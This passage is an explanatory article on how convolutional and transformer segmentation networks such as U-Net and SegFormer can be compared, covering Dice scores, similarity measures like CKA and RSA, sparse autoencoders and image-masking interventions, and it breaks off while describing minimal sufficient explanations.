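# Comparing the internal mechanisms of vision models across architectures with causal interventions

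## Vision networks, segmentation and the meaning of mechanism

Segmentation is the task of assigning a class label to every pixel of an image, such as healthy tissue, swelling or tumour in a brain scan, or road, car or pedestrian in a street photograph. Most segmentation models are convolutional networks or transformers. These differ in architecture, which is the network's fixed design rather than the weights it learns in training. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, while a transformer divides the image into patches and mixes information between them, however far apart they are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know whether these different architectures end up with the same internal workings.

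If a U-Net, the standard convolutional network for medical images, and a transformer outline the same tumour equally well, do they compute the outline in the same way? *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared an enlarged U-Net with a new transformer on MRI scans of breast tumours and found almost equal Dice scores (a measure of overlap, here out of 100): 79.00 for the U-Net and 79.40 for the transformer. Their averages over nine datasets were 81.48 and 81.43.

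In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained many segmentation networks in one software framework. On brain tumours, a plain U-Net scored 91.24 and four transformer-based networks scored between 90.22 and 90.74. The gap was wider on kidney tumours, where the U-Net scored 86.04 and the same four scored between 75.85 and 84.59. Isensee and colleagues describe the brain-tumour scores as saturated, meaning that almost any competent method scores about the same, so a near-tie on that dataset is weak evidence of anything about the networks' internal mechanisms.

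The Dice score itself is simple. It is twice the number of pixels that the predicted region P shares with the true region T (usually one that an expert drew), divided by the sum of the two sizes:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

Two networks can match an expert's mask equally well and still disagree about most of the tumour. If the expert marks 100 pixels as tumour and each network marks 80, 60 of them correctly, each network's Dice score against the expert is 120/180, or 0.67. But the two sets of correct pixels could have as few as 20 in common. If the wrong pixels also fall in different places, the Dice score between the networks' masks is 40/160, or 0.25.

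### One image through a U-Net

Take a single slice of a brain MRI, 256 pixels on each side. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, resized their scans to this format before training both a U-Net and a transformer called SegFormer on them, so the same slice can serve for both. (The networks in the two benchmarks above take 3D blocks cut from a scan, but the operations are the same with cubes in place of squares.)

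*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced a network whose first operation is a 3 × 3 convolution. At each pixel, it multiplies the nine values in the surrounding square by nine weights, adds the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The weights are the same at every position. This produces a new grid of numbers, called a channel, which might have high values wherever a bright area borders a dark one. The network computes 64 such channels, each with its own weights. A second convolution then takes all 64 channels as input, so each number it produces depends on 9 × 64 = 576 earlier ones.

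The network then downsamples the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves its height and width. The convolutions that follow double the number of channels. Four rounds of this turn the slice into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,024 channels (ignoring some border pixels that the original version trims). Each round widens the area of the image that a single number depends on, from 5 × 5 pixels after the first two convolutions to 140 × 140 at the bottom. But downsampling also discards information about position, and a 16 × 16 grid is far too coarse to trace the edge of a tumour.

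The second half of the network, the decoder, restores the resolution. Each of its four steps enlarges the grid, halves the number of channels, and then attaches the channels that the first half, the encoder, had computed at the same resolution. These copies travel along skip connections, paths that carry activations past the layers in between. Two more convolutions merge the coarse and the fine material. At the last layer every pixel has 64 numbers, which a 1 × 1 convolution converts into one score $a_k$ per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

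$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(a_k(x))}{\sum_{k'} \exp(a_{k'}(x))}$$

Here x is the pixel and k is the class, and the model labels each pixel with its most probable class. The U-Net's skip connections give information about a tumour's edge several routes to the output, so disabling the bottom of the network leaves the upper routes open.

### The same image through SegFormer

SegFormer (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) first converts the slice into overlapping 7 × 7 patches spaced four pixels apart, which is in effect a convolution with a stride of four. This gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 positions, each with a vector of 64 numbers in all but the smallest version of the model. The encoder has four stages and merges neighbouring patches between them, so the grid shrinks from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 while the vectors grow.

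Within a stage, the characteristic operation is attention. From the vector at each position the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query with every key, converts the products into weights that sum to one, and outputs the correspondingly weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)V$$

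In the formula, Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_{head}$ is the length of a query. An attention head is one such computation with its own trained weights. SegFormer has one head per block in the first stage and two, five and eight in the later stages. Full attention over 4,096 positions would need about 17 million comparisons, so SegFormer first condenses the keys and values, by a factor of 64 in the first stage and by 16, 4 and 1 in the later ones. For a 256 × 256 slice, this leaves 64 keys in every stage. Together they still cover the whole slice, so a patch in one hemisphere can use information from the other from the first block onwards. Xie and colleagues found that the early stages of their trained networks attended mostly to nearby patches and that only the last stage attended widely across the image.

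The block adds the result of attention to the vectors that were already there instead of replacing them, a step known as a residual addition. A small feed-forward network follows, with another residual addition:

$$x_{out} = \text{MLP}(\text{GELU}(\text{Conv}_{3\times3}(\text{MLP}(x_{in})))) + x_{in}$$

MLP here means a layer that works on each position separately, and GELU is a smooth function similar to the U-Net's cut-off at zero. SegFormer needs the 3 × 3 convolution in the middle because attention alone does not account for where a patch lies. The convolution provides that information through the way it handles the image border. Because of the additions, the vector at any point in a stage is a running sum that includes a contribution from every earlier block in that stage.

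SegFormer's decoder is small, with 3.3 million of the 64.1 million parameters in the B4 version that Ahmed and colleagues used. It converts the vectors from all four stages to the same length, enlarges the grids to 64 × 64, stacks them, and applies two more layers to each position separately. This produces a 64 × 64 map of class scores, which software then enlarges to the size of the slice.

### Why the parts do not line up

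The U-Net and SegFormer both contain a 64 × 64 grid, but the two grids differ in what they represent. In the U-Net's encoder, the grid has 256 channels and comes after six convolutions, and each of its values depends on at most 32 × 32 pixels. SegFormer's grid has 64 channels and comes after attention across the slice. Individual components don't correspond either. A U-Net channel applies the same weights at every position, whereas an attention head computes its weights from each image and its output spreads over all the numbers in the vector. The decoders also have different jobs. When Xie and colleagues attached SegFormer's light decoder to a convolutional encoder, ResNet50, it reached a mean intersection over union (a stricter measure related to Dice) of 34.7 on a benchmark of everyday scenes, against 45.4 with a transformer encoder of about the same size. They attributed the gap to the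 smaller area on which the convolutional encoder's values depend, though the two encoders also differ in other ways.

Matching part to part would be doubtful even between networks of the same design, because there is no reason to expect two U-Nets trained from different random weights to have similar channels at the same index. The parts named in an architecture diagram may also be the wrong units to compare. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations spread over more than one layer.

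The labels "convolutional" and "transformer" can also mislead, because many medical segmentation networks called transformers are hybrids. Wald and colleagues examined nine popular ones. In the most extreme case, SwinUNETR, transformer blocks hold only 7.9% of the parameters, and the rest of the network has nearly twice as many parameters as an entire standard U-Net. When they replaced the transformer blocks with identity layers, which return their input unchanged, six of the nine networks lost less than 3% of their performance. Wald and colleagues appear to have trained the reduced versions afresh, so the result shows what the remaining layers can learn to do on their own, not what the transformer blocks did in the original trained networks.

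Of their own two designs, Primus produces its patches in one step and PrimusV2 uses a short chain of convolutional blocks. The medium-sized versions averaged 87.85 and 88.91 on four development datasets. Without the transformer, Primus fell to 19.78 and PrimusV2 only to 83.98. Two models with almost the same score can therefore differ greatly in how well their convolutions perform without the transformer.

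### Components, mechanisms and interventions

An activation is a number computed inside a network for a given input, such as the value of one U-Net channel at one position. A representation is the pattern of activations at one place in a network over many inputs, such as all the numbers in the 16 × 16 grid recorded for a thousand slices. A component is a part of a network that a researcher can change separately, whether a channel, an attention head or a whole layer. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of component determines how detailed any finding can be. An experiment on whole layers, for instance, cannot show which channel mattered.

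A mechanism consists of the components and causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. A channel may take high values on every tumour in a dataset and still have no effect on the segmentation mask, because later layers multiply it by something close to zero. Detecting this requires changing the channel's activations, not just recording them. A causal intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, followed by a measurement of the effect on the output. Cirillo and colleagues reserve the term for changes to activations. Including changes to inputs is more useful for comparing architectures, because two networks that share no components can still receive the same altered image.

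Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Activation patching is based on the last of these replacements and can show whether a component carries the information that distinguishes two images.

Since channels and heads make poor units, researchers often look for better ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. It takes a vector of activations x with d numbers and encodes it as a longer vector h with n numbers, then decodes h into an approximation of x:

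$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of h is a latent. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of latents, so that most are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each latent will then represent a single thing, such as the rim of a tumour. Ahmed and colleagues enforce sparsity directly, keeping an average of 32 latents active per sample from a dictionary 16 times as long as the original vector. Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means scaling or shifting a latent before decoding. The method has two limits that matter for comparing models. The dictionary may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for, as Cirillo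 and colleagues note, and the numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 212 of the U-Net's autoencoder cannot be assumed to match latent 212 of SegFormer's.

### Five claims of sameness

Saying that two networks work "in the same way" can mean any of five things. From weakest to strongest, the networks may have the same outputs, use the same evidence, encode the same information, carry out the same algorithm, or share the same implementation. Each claim needs its own test, because showing that one holds does not show that the next does.

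Two networks have the same outputs if their masks agree pixel by pixel, including any errors. Testing this requires scoring the networks' masks against each other, because scoring both against the expert's can hide the kind of disagreement worked out above. The result also applies only to the kind of image tested, since two networks might produce matching masks on scans of adults but different masks on scans of children.

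Networks with matching outputs may use different evidence. Sharkey and colleagues note that image classifiers have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. When segmenting a tumour in a brain scan, one network might depend on a bright rim around the tumour and another on a difference between the two hemispheres. As long as both cues occur together, the networks will produce the same masks. To find out which cue each network uses, a researcher has to alter the image so that only one cue is present.

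The claim that two networks encode the same information is about their representations. It would hold if, for example, researchers could work out a tumour's distance from the skull equally well from either network's activations. They test the claim by comparing activations over many images, often with a similarity score such as CKA (centred kernel alignment). The claim's place in the ranking from weak to strong is only rough. A network can encode information that has no influence on its output, so two networks may encode the same information and still base their masks on different parts of it.

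To carry out the same algorithm, two networks must also compute the same intermediate quantities, each affecting the next in the same order. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms, whereas a person would get the same answers by adding and carrying. In segmentation, one network might locate a boundary and fill it in, while another classifies each pixel by its surroundings and then discards isolated specks. A test must intervene on a supposed intermediate quantity, such as the position of the boundary, and check that both networks' masks change as they should under the proposed algorithm.

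Two networks have the same implementation if they have the same components with the same connections, apart from their order. Two U-Nets could meet this standard. Exchanging two channels of a U-Net, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, leaves its computation unchanged, so the appropriate test is to search for reorderings that make the two networks match. A U-Net and a SegFormer cannot meet the standard at the level of channels and heads, because the U-Net has no attention heads to compare. For this pair, the claims left to investigate concern outputs, evidence, information and algorithm.

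## What comparing activations shows and what it leaves open

The easiest way to compare a U-Net with a SegFormer is to run both on the same scans and record their activations, which doesn't require retraining or altering either network. But the two recordings have different lengths and no common order. The U-Net's coarsest grid alone has 262,144 activations per slice.

### How RSA and CKA work

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing images within each network before comparing the networks. For each network, the researcher makes a table with one row and one column per image, where each entry gives the similarity between the network's activations for two of the images. With a thousand images, both tables have a thousand rows and columns, however many activations the networks have, so the researcher can measure how closely the tables agree. Neuroscientists use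 the method to compare brain areas, people and species, and to compare brains with artificial networks.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a related score for neural networks, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X holds the activations of one layer, with a row for each image and a column for each activation, and Y holds the activations of a layer in the other network for the same images. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the simplest version of the score, linear CKA, is:

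$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is the sum, over all images, of the product of one activation from Y and one from X. The entry is far from zero when the two activations rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. The squared Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$, is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the numerator measures how strongly the two layers vary together across all pairs of activations. The denominator is the product of the unsquared norms of $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. If each layer has only one activation, CKA is the squared correlation between the two.

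Linear CKA is also a form of RSA. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ is a table of similarities between images, and the numerator above equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$.

The score stays the same if a researcher reorders the activations, multiplies them all by the same number, or rotates them, which mixes the activations but preserves the distances between images. Other invertible linear maps, such as stretching one activation more than the others, do change the score, even though a later layer could undo them. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, because they proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many activations as there are images (provided that the images' activations are linearly independent). With 262,144 activations per slice and a thousand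 slices, such a measure would be useless for the U-Net.

To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older method. CKA's advantage did not extend to language transformers, where all the methods did reasonably well. The test shows only whether a method matches layers by depth, so two layers with a high score may still serve different functions.

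### Results from vision models

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared activations in vision transformers and ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. All the models were image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Activations in the lower half of a ResNet's layers were similar to those in about the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers, and activations in the upper half were similar to those in roughly the next third. The transformer's final layers had no close match in the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues suspected that these layers mainly process the CLS token, an extra vector that gathers information for the classification. SegFormer has no such vector, so this part of the mismatch may not carry over to segmentation.

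Raghu and colleagues also looked for the causes of the differences. In the transformer's first block, the attention heads that attended to nearby patches produced activations much like those of early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as they included heads with a longer reach. Early and late layers were also more alike in the transformer than in the ResNet. To find out why, they trained new transformers without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it, and performance dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This explains why a transformer's layers resemble each other but, like Wald and colleagues' retraining, it doesn't show what the original networks relied on.

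CKA has also been used to compare segmentation networks. In *DBAT*, Heng, Dasmahapatra and Kim (2023) built a network that labels each pixel by material, such as wood, fabric or glass. They started from Swin, a transformer that attends within small windows, and added modules that combine information from patches of several sizes. Their network labelled 86.85% of pixels correctly on their main dataset, against 84.70% for plain Swin. The two networks have the same design for the first 106 layers. CKA between them was high in the early part of this stretch, declined towards its end, and was low again where the added modules merged their information. These scores show where the networks diverge, but not whether the divergence accounts for the gain of about two percentage points in accuracy.

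Heng and colleagues also trained their network five times and found an average CKA of 0.9583 between the runs, which they took as a sign that the network is robust to its starting weights. They don't report this figure for the other networks. Their networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and this shared starting point could explain part of the similarity.

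CKA does not show what the activations represent, so Heng and colleagues labelled individual units using network dissection. This method converts each unit's activations into a mask of the places where the unit responds most, then compares the mask with regions that people have labelled as colours, textures, objects, parts or scenes. The unit receives the label with the best overlap, provided that the intersection over union (the shared pixels divided by all the pixels in either region) is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that if the mask and a texture region each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight.

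The labels given to units differed even between convolutional networks with similar accuracy. ResNet-152, ResNeSt-101 and EfficientNet-b5 classified between 80.68% and 83.17% of pixels correctly. EfficientNet-b5 was the most accurate but had almost no texture units, while the other two had many. Heng and colleagues suggest that it may infer the material from the object, for instance by labelling anything that looks like a bed as fabric. This shortcut could still score well because people had annotated only parts of each material region. But most units get no label, as Heng and colleagues acknowledge, and some of these respond to mixtures of textures and objects. EfficientNet-b5 could therefore encode texture across many units that are not labelled as texture units.

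More recently, *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six convolutional networks and two vision transformers using human brain activity as a common reference. The brain data were EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, taken from ten people looking at photographs. The researchers compressed each layer's activations, fitted a regression to predict the EEG signal from them, and correlated the predictions with the recordings for 200 new images, rather than using CKA or RSA. The convolutional networks did best in their early and middle layers, with peak correlations between 0.636 and 0.654, and worse towards the output. The transformers' deep layers continued to predict the later part of the brain's response.

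Baghel and colleagues' results depended heavily on which activations they used. With only the CLS token, CLIP-ViT, a transformer trained to match images with captions, reached a correlation of 0.476 when they combined all its layers. Including the vector for every patch raised this to 0.640, close to the 0.659 reached by CLIP-RN50, a convolutional network with the same training objective. That increase of 0.164 is much larger than the remaining difference of 0.019 between the architectures.

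Baghel and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks match the brain less well in deep layers because classification training discards whatever doesn't help to tell the categories apart. But they also found a decline in CLIP-RN50 and MoCo-v1, which were not trained on classification, and this gives reason to doubt the explanation. They also cite a larger study by Conwell and colleagues (2024) using fMRI, a different kind of brain recording, which found that the two architectures match the brain about equally well when their training is the same. Baghel and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, so the cause of the decline remains open.

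### From similar activations to the same mechanism

Suppose a U-Net layer and a SegFormer layer have a CKA of 0.95 on a thousand scans. To conclude that the networks outline tumours by the same mechanism, a researcher has to assume that these scans would reveal any difference between the networks, that the score gives most weight to the activations the networks use, and that whatever the activations encode affects the mask.

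The choice of scans can hide a difference completely. Suppose one activation in the U-Net is 1 when a tumour has a bright rim and 0 otherwise, and one in SegFormer is 1 when the two hemispheres differ and 0 otherwise. If every tumour in the test set has both signs and every healthy scan has neither, the two activations are identical and CKA is 1. Now suppose the same networks are tested on 100 scans, of which 45 have both signs, 45 have neither, five have only the rim and five have only the asymmetry. The correlation is then 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. If the same networks are tested on scans where all four combinations are equally common, CKA is 0.

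A collection of ordinary hospital scans is likely to resemble the first case more than the last, because signs of disease tend to occur together. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a related problem with RSA. Two representations can have matching similarity tables for a limited set of images but different ones for the full range, and the choice of images can hide or exaggerate the difference.

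The assumption about weighting fails for a different reason. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can also be written as:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each $u$ is a pattern of variation across the images (a principal component), and its $\lambda$ is the variance it accounts for. The formula compares every pattern in one layer with every pattern in the other and weights each comparison by the two variances, so patterns with large variance dominate the score whether or not the network uses them.

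For example, suppose each layer has two uncorrelated activations. One follows the overall brightness of the scan and is the same in both networks. The other follows the tumour's rim in the U-Net and its texture in SegFormer, which are uncorrelated with each other. If the brightness activation has ten times the standard deviation of the other, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. If it has only three times the standard deviation, CKA is still 0.988. CKA would therefore stay close to 1 even if the masks depended entirely on the rim in one network and on the texture in the other.

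Trained networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons that have little to do with how the networks use them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment in which many small networks each learned to output two features of varying difficulty. A good measure of shared computation would give the highest scores to pairs of networks with the same two tasks and lower scores to pairs with only one in common. RSA gave a distorted version of this pattern because of biases in how the networks represented the features. The paper also cites earlier works, including one by Dujmović and colleagues (2023), that noted that RSA may be an imperfect guide to similarity of computation.

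There is still a case for weighting by variance. Kornblith and colleagues observed that networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance patterns, and that networks tend to learn along such patterns first. Their networks sorted pictures into ten classes, and near the output two networks shared about ten patterns, as one would expect if the shared variation consisted largely of differences between the classes. High variance is therefore a reasonable first guess at what matters to a classifier near its output. It is a weaker guess when the model is detecting a tumour that fills a small part of a scan, because most of the variation between scans is then unrelated to the tumour.

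### Identical activations, different uses

The remaining assumption is that whatever a network encodes affects its output. This can fail even when the activations are identical and the test images are ideal. For example, two tiny networks could each have a shape activation, which is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and a colour activation, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The shape network multiplies the shape activation by 1 and the colour activation by 0 to get its output, and the colour network does the reverse.

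| Image | Shape activation | Colour activation | Shape network's output | Colour network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red square | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two networks have the same activations, so X equals Y. The numerator and denominator in the formula for linear CKA are both 4² + 4² = 32, so the score is exactly 1. Yet setting the shape activation to zero makes the shape network output 0 for every image and leaves the colour network's outputs unchanged. CKA can't distinguish the two networks because its formula includes the activations but not the weights that map them to the output.

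The researcher could have found the difference by comparing the networks' outputs instead, since the outputs in the table are uncorrelated and would give a CKA of 0. But this comparison works only because the test set contains blue circles and red squares. If it had only red circles and blue squares, the activations at every layer and the outputs would match perfectly. Zeroing the shape activation would still distinguish the two networks on those images.

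Real networks seldom ignore an activation completely, so the differences are usually a matter of degree. Neuroscience has the same problem. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) cautions that later brain regions may not have access to the full pattern of activity that a scanner or electrode records.

### Selective units and readable latents

Researchers can look for individual components that respond selectively, for example to one texture or one kind of tissue, instead of scoring whole layers. Knowing what activates a component doesn't show how the output would change without it, even if a clear label makes the component seem easier to connect to a mechanism.

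A selective component can be removed with little effect on a model's output. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, measured both selectivity and the effect of removal in a transformer that predicts values in tables of data. Two of the three attention heads in its first layer were equally selective. Both scored 0.22 on a scale of how widely a head spreads its attention over the input, where 0 is complete concentration and 1 is an even spread. Removing one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other two heads at any layer. Removing the other equally selective head had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in that layer on a second task. Both tasks used artificial data and the model doesn't process images, so the result doesn't show how often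 this happens in a U-Net.

Selective components may still matter, because their importance depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Heng and colleagues' main dataset has 16 materials. If removing a unit ruined the labelling of foliage and nothing else, accuracy averaged over all pixels might barely change, and the unit would look unimportant. A fair test of that unit has to report the effect on foliage separately. Heng and colleagues removed whole modules from their network, and accuracy fell by 1.61 points without the module that merges features. But they never removed the texture units they had labelled, so the importance of those units is unknown.

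Another difficulty is that a sparse autoencoder latent can have a clear label even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread.

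To measure how interpretable the latents were, Heap and colleagues took 100 from each autoencoder. Another language model read passages in which a latent was active, wrote an explanation of what it responds to, and then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the latent. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector each time a word occurred, which destroyed the link between words and activations. The scores fell to near chance.

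Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they checked whether each latent responded to many different words or only to one or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things, while in the random models latents responded to particular words in every layer. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average interpretability score isn't evidence of learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

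One explanation they offer is that text already contains many features that each occur rarely, and that random layers preserve this structure. Images have similar structure. An autoencoder trained on an untrained U-Net might well have a latent that follows the edge of the skull, because the edge is prominent in every scan and a random filter still responds to it. The result for language models may not carry over in full, but it suggests that studies comparing latents across architectures, such as Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of U-Net and SegFormer, should repeat the analysis on untrained copies of both networks. If the untrained copies have equally many matching latents, the matches come from the images. CKA has already passed one check of this kind. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks than between networks trained on two different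 datasets.

### Different activations, same computation

A low similarity score can also be misleading, because two networks can produce the same outputs from different activations. The U-Net's last layer turns 64 channels into class scores. If we copy the network, multiply the weights leading into one of these channels and its bias by ten, and divide the weights leading out of it by ten, the channel's values become ten times as large, but the class scores and masks stay the same for every input.

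Suppose the 64 channels were uncorrelated and varied equally before the change, and treat each pixel as a row of X. The CKA between the original layer and its copy is then:

$$\frac{63 + 10^2}{\sqrt{64}\,\sqrt{63 + 10^4}} \approx 0.20$$

A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the two networks had little in common. The exact figure would be different for a real U-Net, because its channels are correlated and vary unequally, but the example relies only on a change of scale.

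Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth describe a case that is harder to dismiss than stretching a channel, which one could call an artificial trick that a better score would correct for. They consider four artificial neurons that respond to a direction on a circle, such as the orientation of a line. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is greatest at its preferred direction and falls to zero 90 degrees away on either side. An angle φ sets the first neuron's preferred direction and therefore the other three.

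The value of φ makes no difference to what the neurons encode. Subtracting the activations of two opposite neurons gives one coordinate of the direction, subtracting the other two gives the second coordinate, and together they recover the direction exactly. But φ does change the RSA table. For four test directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the similarity between neighbouring directions is

$$\rho(\varphi) = \sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi$$

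When φ is 0, this value is 0 and the four directions look entirely unrelated. When φ is 45 degrees, the value is 0.5. The two versions differ only in the starting point of an evenly spaced set of neurons, yet linear CKA between them, computed on the same four directions, is 0.82.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this. If a task treats all directions alike, and all directions are equally common, then shifting the whole code around the circle leaves the best possible performance unchanged. But the RSA table stays the same only if the shift amounts to a rotation of the activations, which it generally doesn't once neurons cut off negative values. They also found the effect in networks trained on images, and showed that continued training can make the code drift, and the table with it. They note that earlier work, including Ding and colleagues (2021) and Davari and colleagues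 (2023), had already found changes that alter the similarity table and preserve the function, but those changes were much less constrained than a shift around a circle.

The result applies only when the task respects the symmetry, and tasks on medical images may not. Brain scans, for example, have a standard orientation, and left and right can mean different things to a doctor. Two networks that encode direction differently might therefore also perform differently, and a difference between their similarity tables could then be informative.

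Low scores can also come from recording the wrong activations. Baghel and colleagues got a correlation of 0.476 for CLIP-ViT using the CLS token, which would have suggested a large gap between the architectures if they had stopped there. For segmentation, the equivalent choice is whether to keep the activations at every position or average them over the scan. Averaging would discard the tumour's location, which is most of what a segmentation network has to compute.

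### Similarity scores as a screening method

The best argument for similarity scores is that they take little compute. To compare every layer of a U-Net with every layer of SegFormer on a thousand slices, a researcher runs each network a thousand times and computes the scores from the recorded activations. Switching off the 1,024 channels in the U-Net's lowest-resolution layer one at a time would take more than a million runs on the same slices for that layer alone. It therefore makes sense to use similarity scores to decide where to intervene.

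Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. CKA showed that more than half of the layers had almost the same activations as the last one, which suggested that these layers were doing nothing useful. They tested this separately by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifier's accuracy kept rising with depth in the shallower networks but stopped rising less than halfway through the eight-fold network, which supported what CKA had suggested.

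*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* defends RSA on similar grounds, as an exploratory tool that can guide more focused models, which then predict the effects of perturbations. A high CKA between two layers could likewise suggest where to try model stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the late layers of another. A low score would be a reason to check the scale of the activations and how they were averaged before looking for a difference in mechanism. Heng and colleagues' unit labels also lead to a prediction testable on the trained networks. If EfficientNet-b5 identifies materials by the objects they belong to, then changing the texture of a bed while keeping its outline should affect EfficientNet-b5's labels less than ResNet-152's.

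## Changing the image to find what each architecture relies on

A researcher can test Heng and colleagues' suggestion about beds by changing only the photographs. EfficientNet-b5 and ResNet-152 receive the same altered pixels, so the researcher can count how many of the bed's pixels change label in each without matching components between the two networks. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, point out that the researcher also needs only the network's outputs, not its weights, and can look at the altered image to check that it shows the intended change.

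A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the altered pixels. It is harder to say what the alteration changed. Blurring the bed removes the weave of the blanket but also softens the bed's outline. Researchers use four main kinds of alteration, which hold different things fixed:

| Alteration | What changes | What should stay the same |
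|---|---|---|
| Masking | Some pixels become black, grey or blurred | The remaining pixels |
| Cue conflict | An object takes on the texture of another | The object's shape |
| Cue suppression | One cue, such as texture, becomes weaker | The other cues |
| Generative editing | One property, such as hair colour | Everything else in the picture |

Only masking does this exactly. The other three are approximate, and much of the disagreement about their results is over how approximate they are.

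Most of this research uses image classifiers. To adapt it to segmentation, a researcher could hide part of a scan and measure how the labels change in the visible part. Some differences between models would follow from the architecture alone. In a plain U-Net, each pixel's label depends on a limited window of the scan, so hiding something outside that window cannot change the label, whereas in SegFormer, hiding something equally far away can.

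### Which patches are enough

Jiang, Khorram and Li used masking to compare 13 image classifiers in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (released in 2022 and published at the CVPR conference in 2024). Five were convolutional networks (VGG19 and four versions of ResNet50), seven were transformers, and one was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Three of the transformers learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, a procedure called distillation.

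For each image, Jiang and colleagues divided the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred all but a few of the 49 patches. They then looked for the smallest sets of sharp patches that kept the network almost as confident as it was on the full image. Trying every combination would take too long, so they used a beam search, which keeps only the five most promising combinations at each step. A set of patches N qualifies as a minimal sufficient explanation if

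$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(I), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(I)$$

Here $f_c(I)$ is the probability that the network gives its predicted class c on the full image, and $f_c(N)$ is the probability when only the patches in N are sharp. The second condition requires that no smaller set within N would suffice. An image can have several such explanations.

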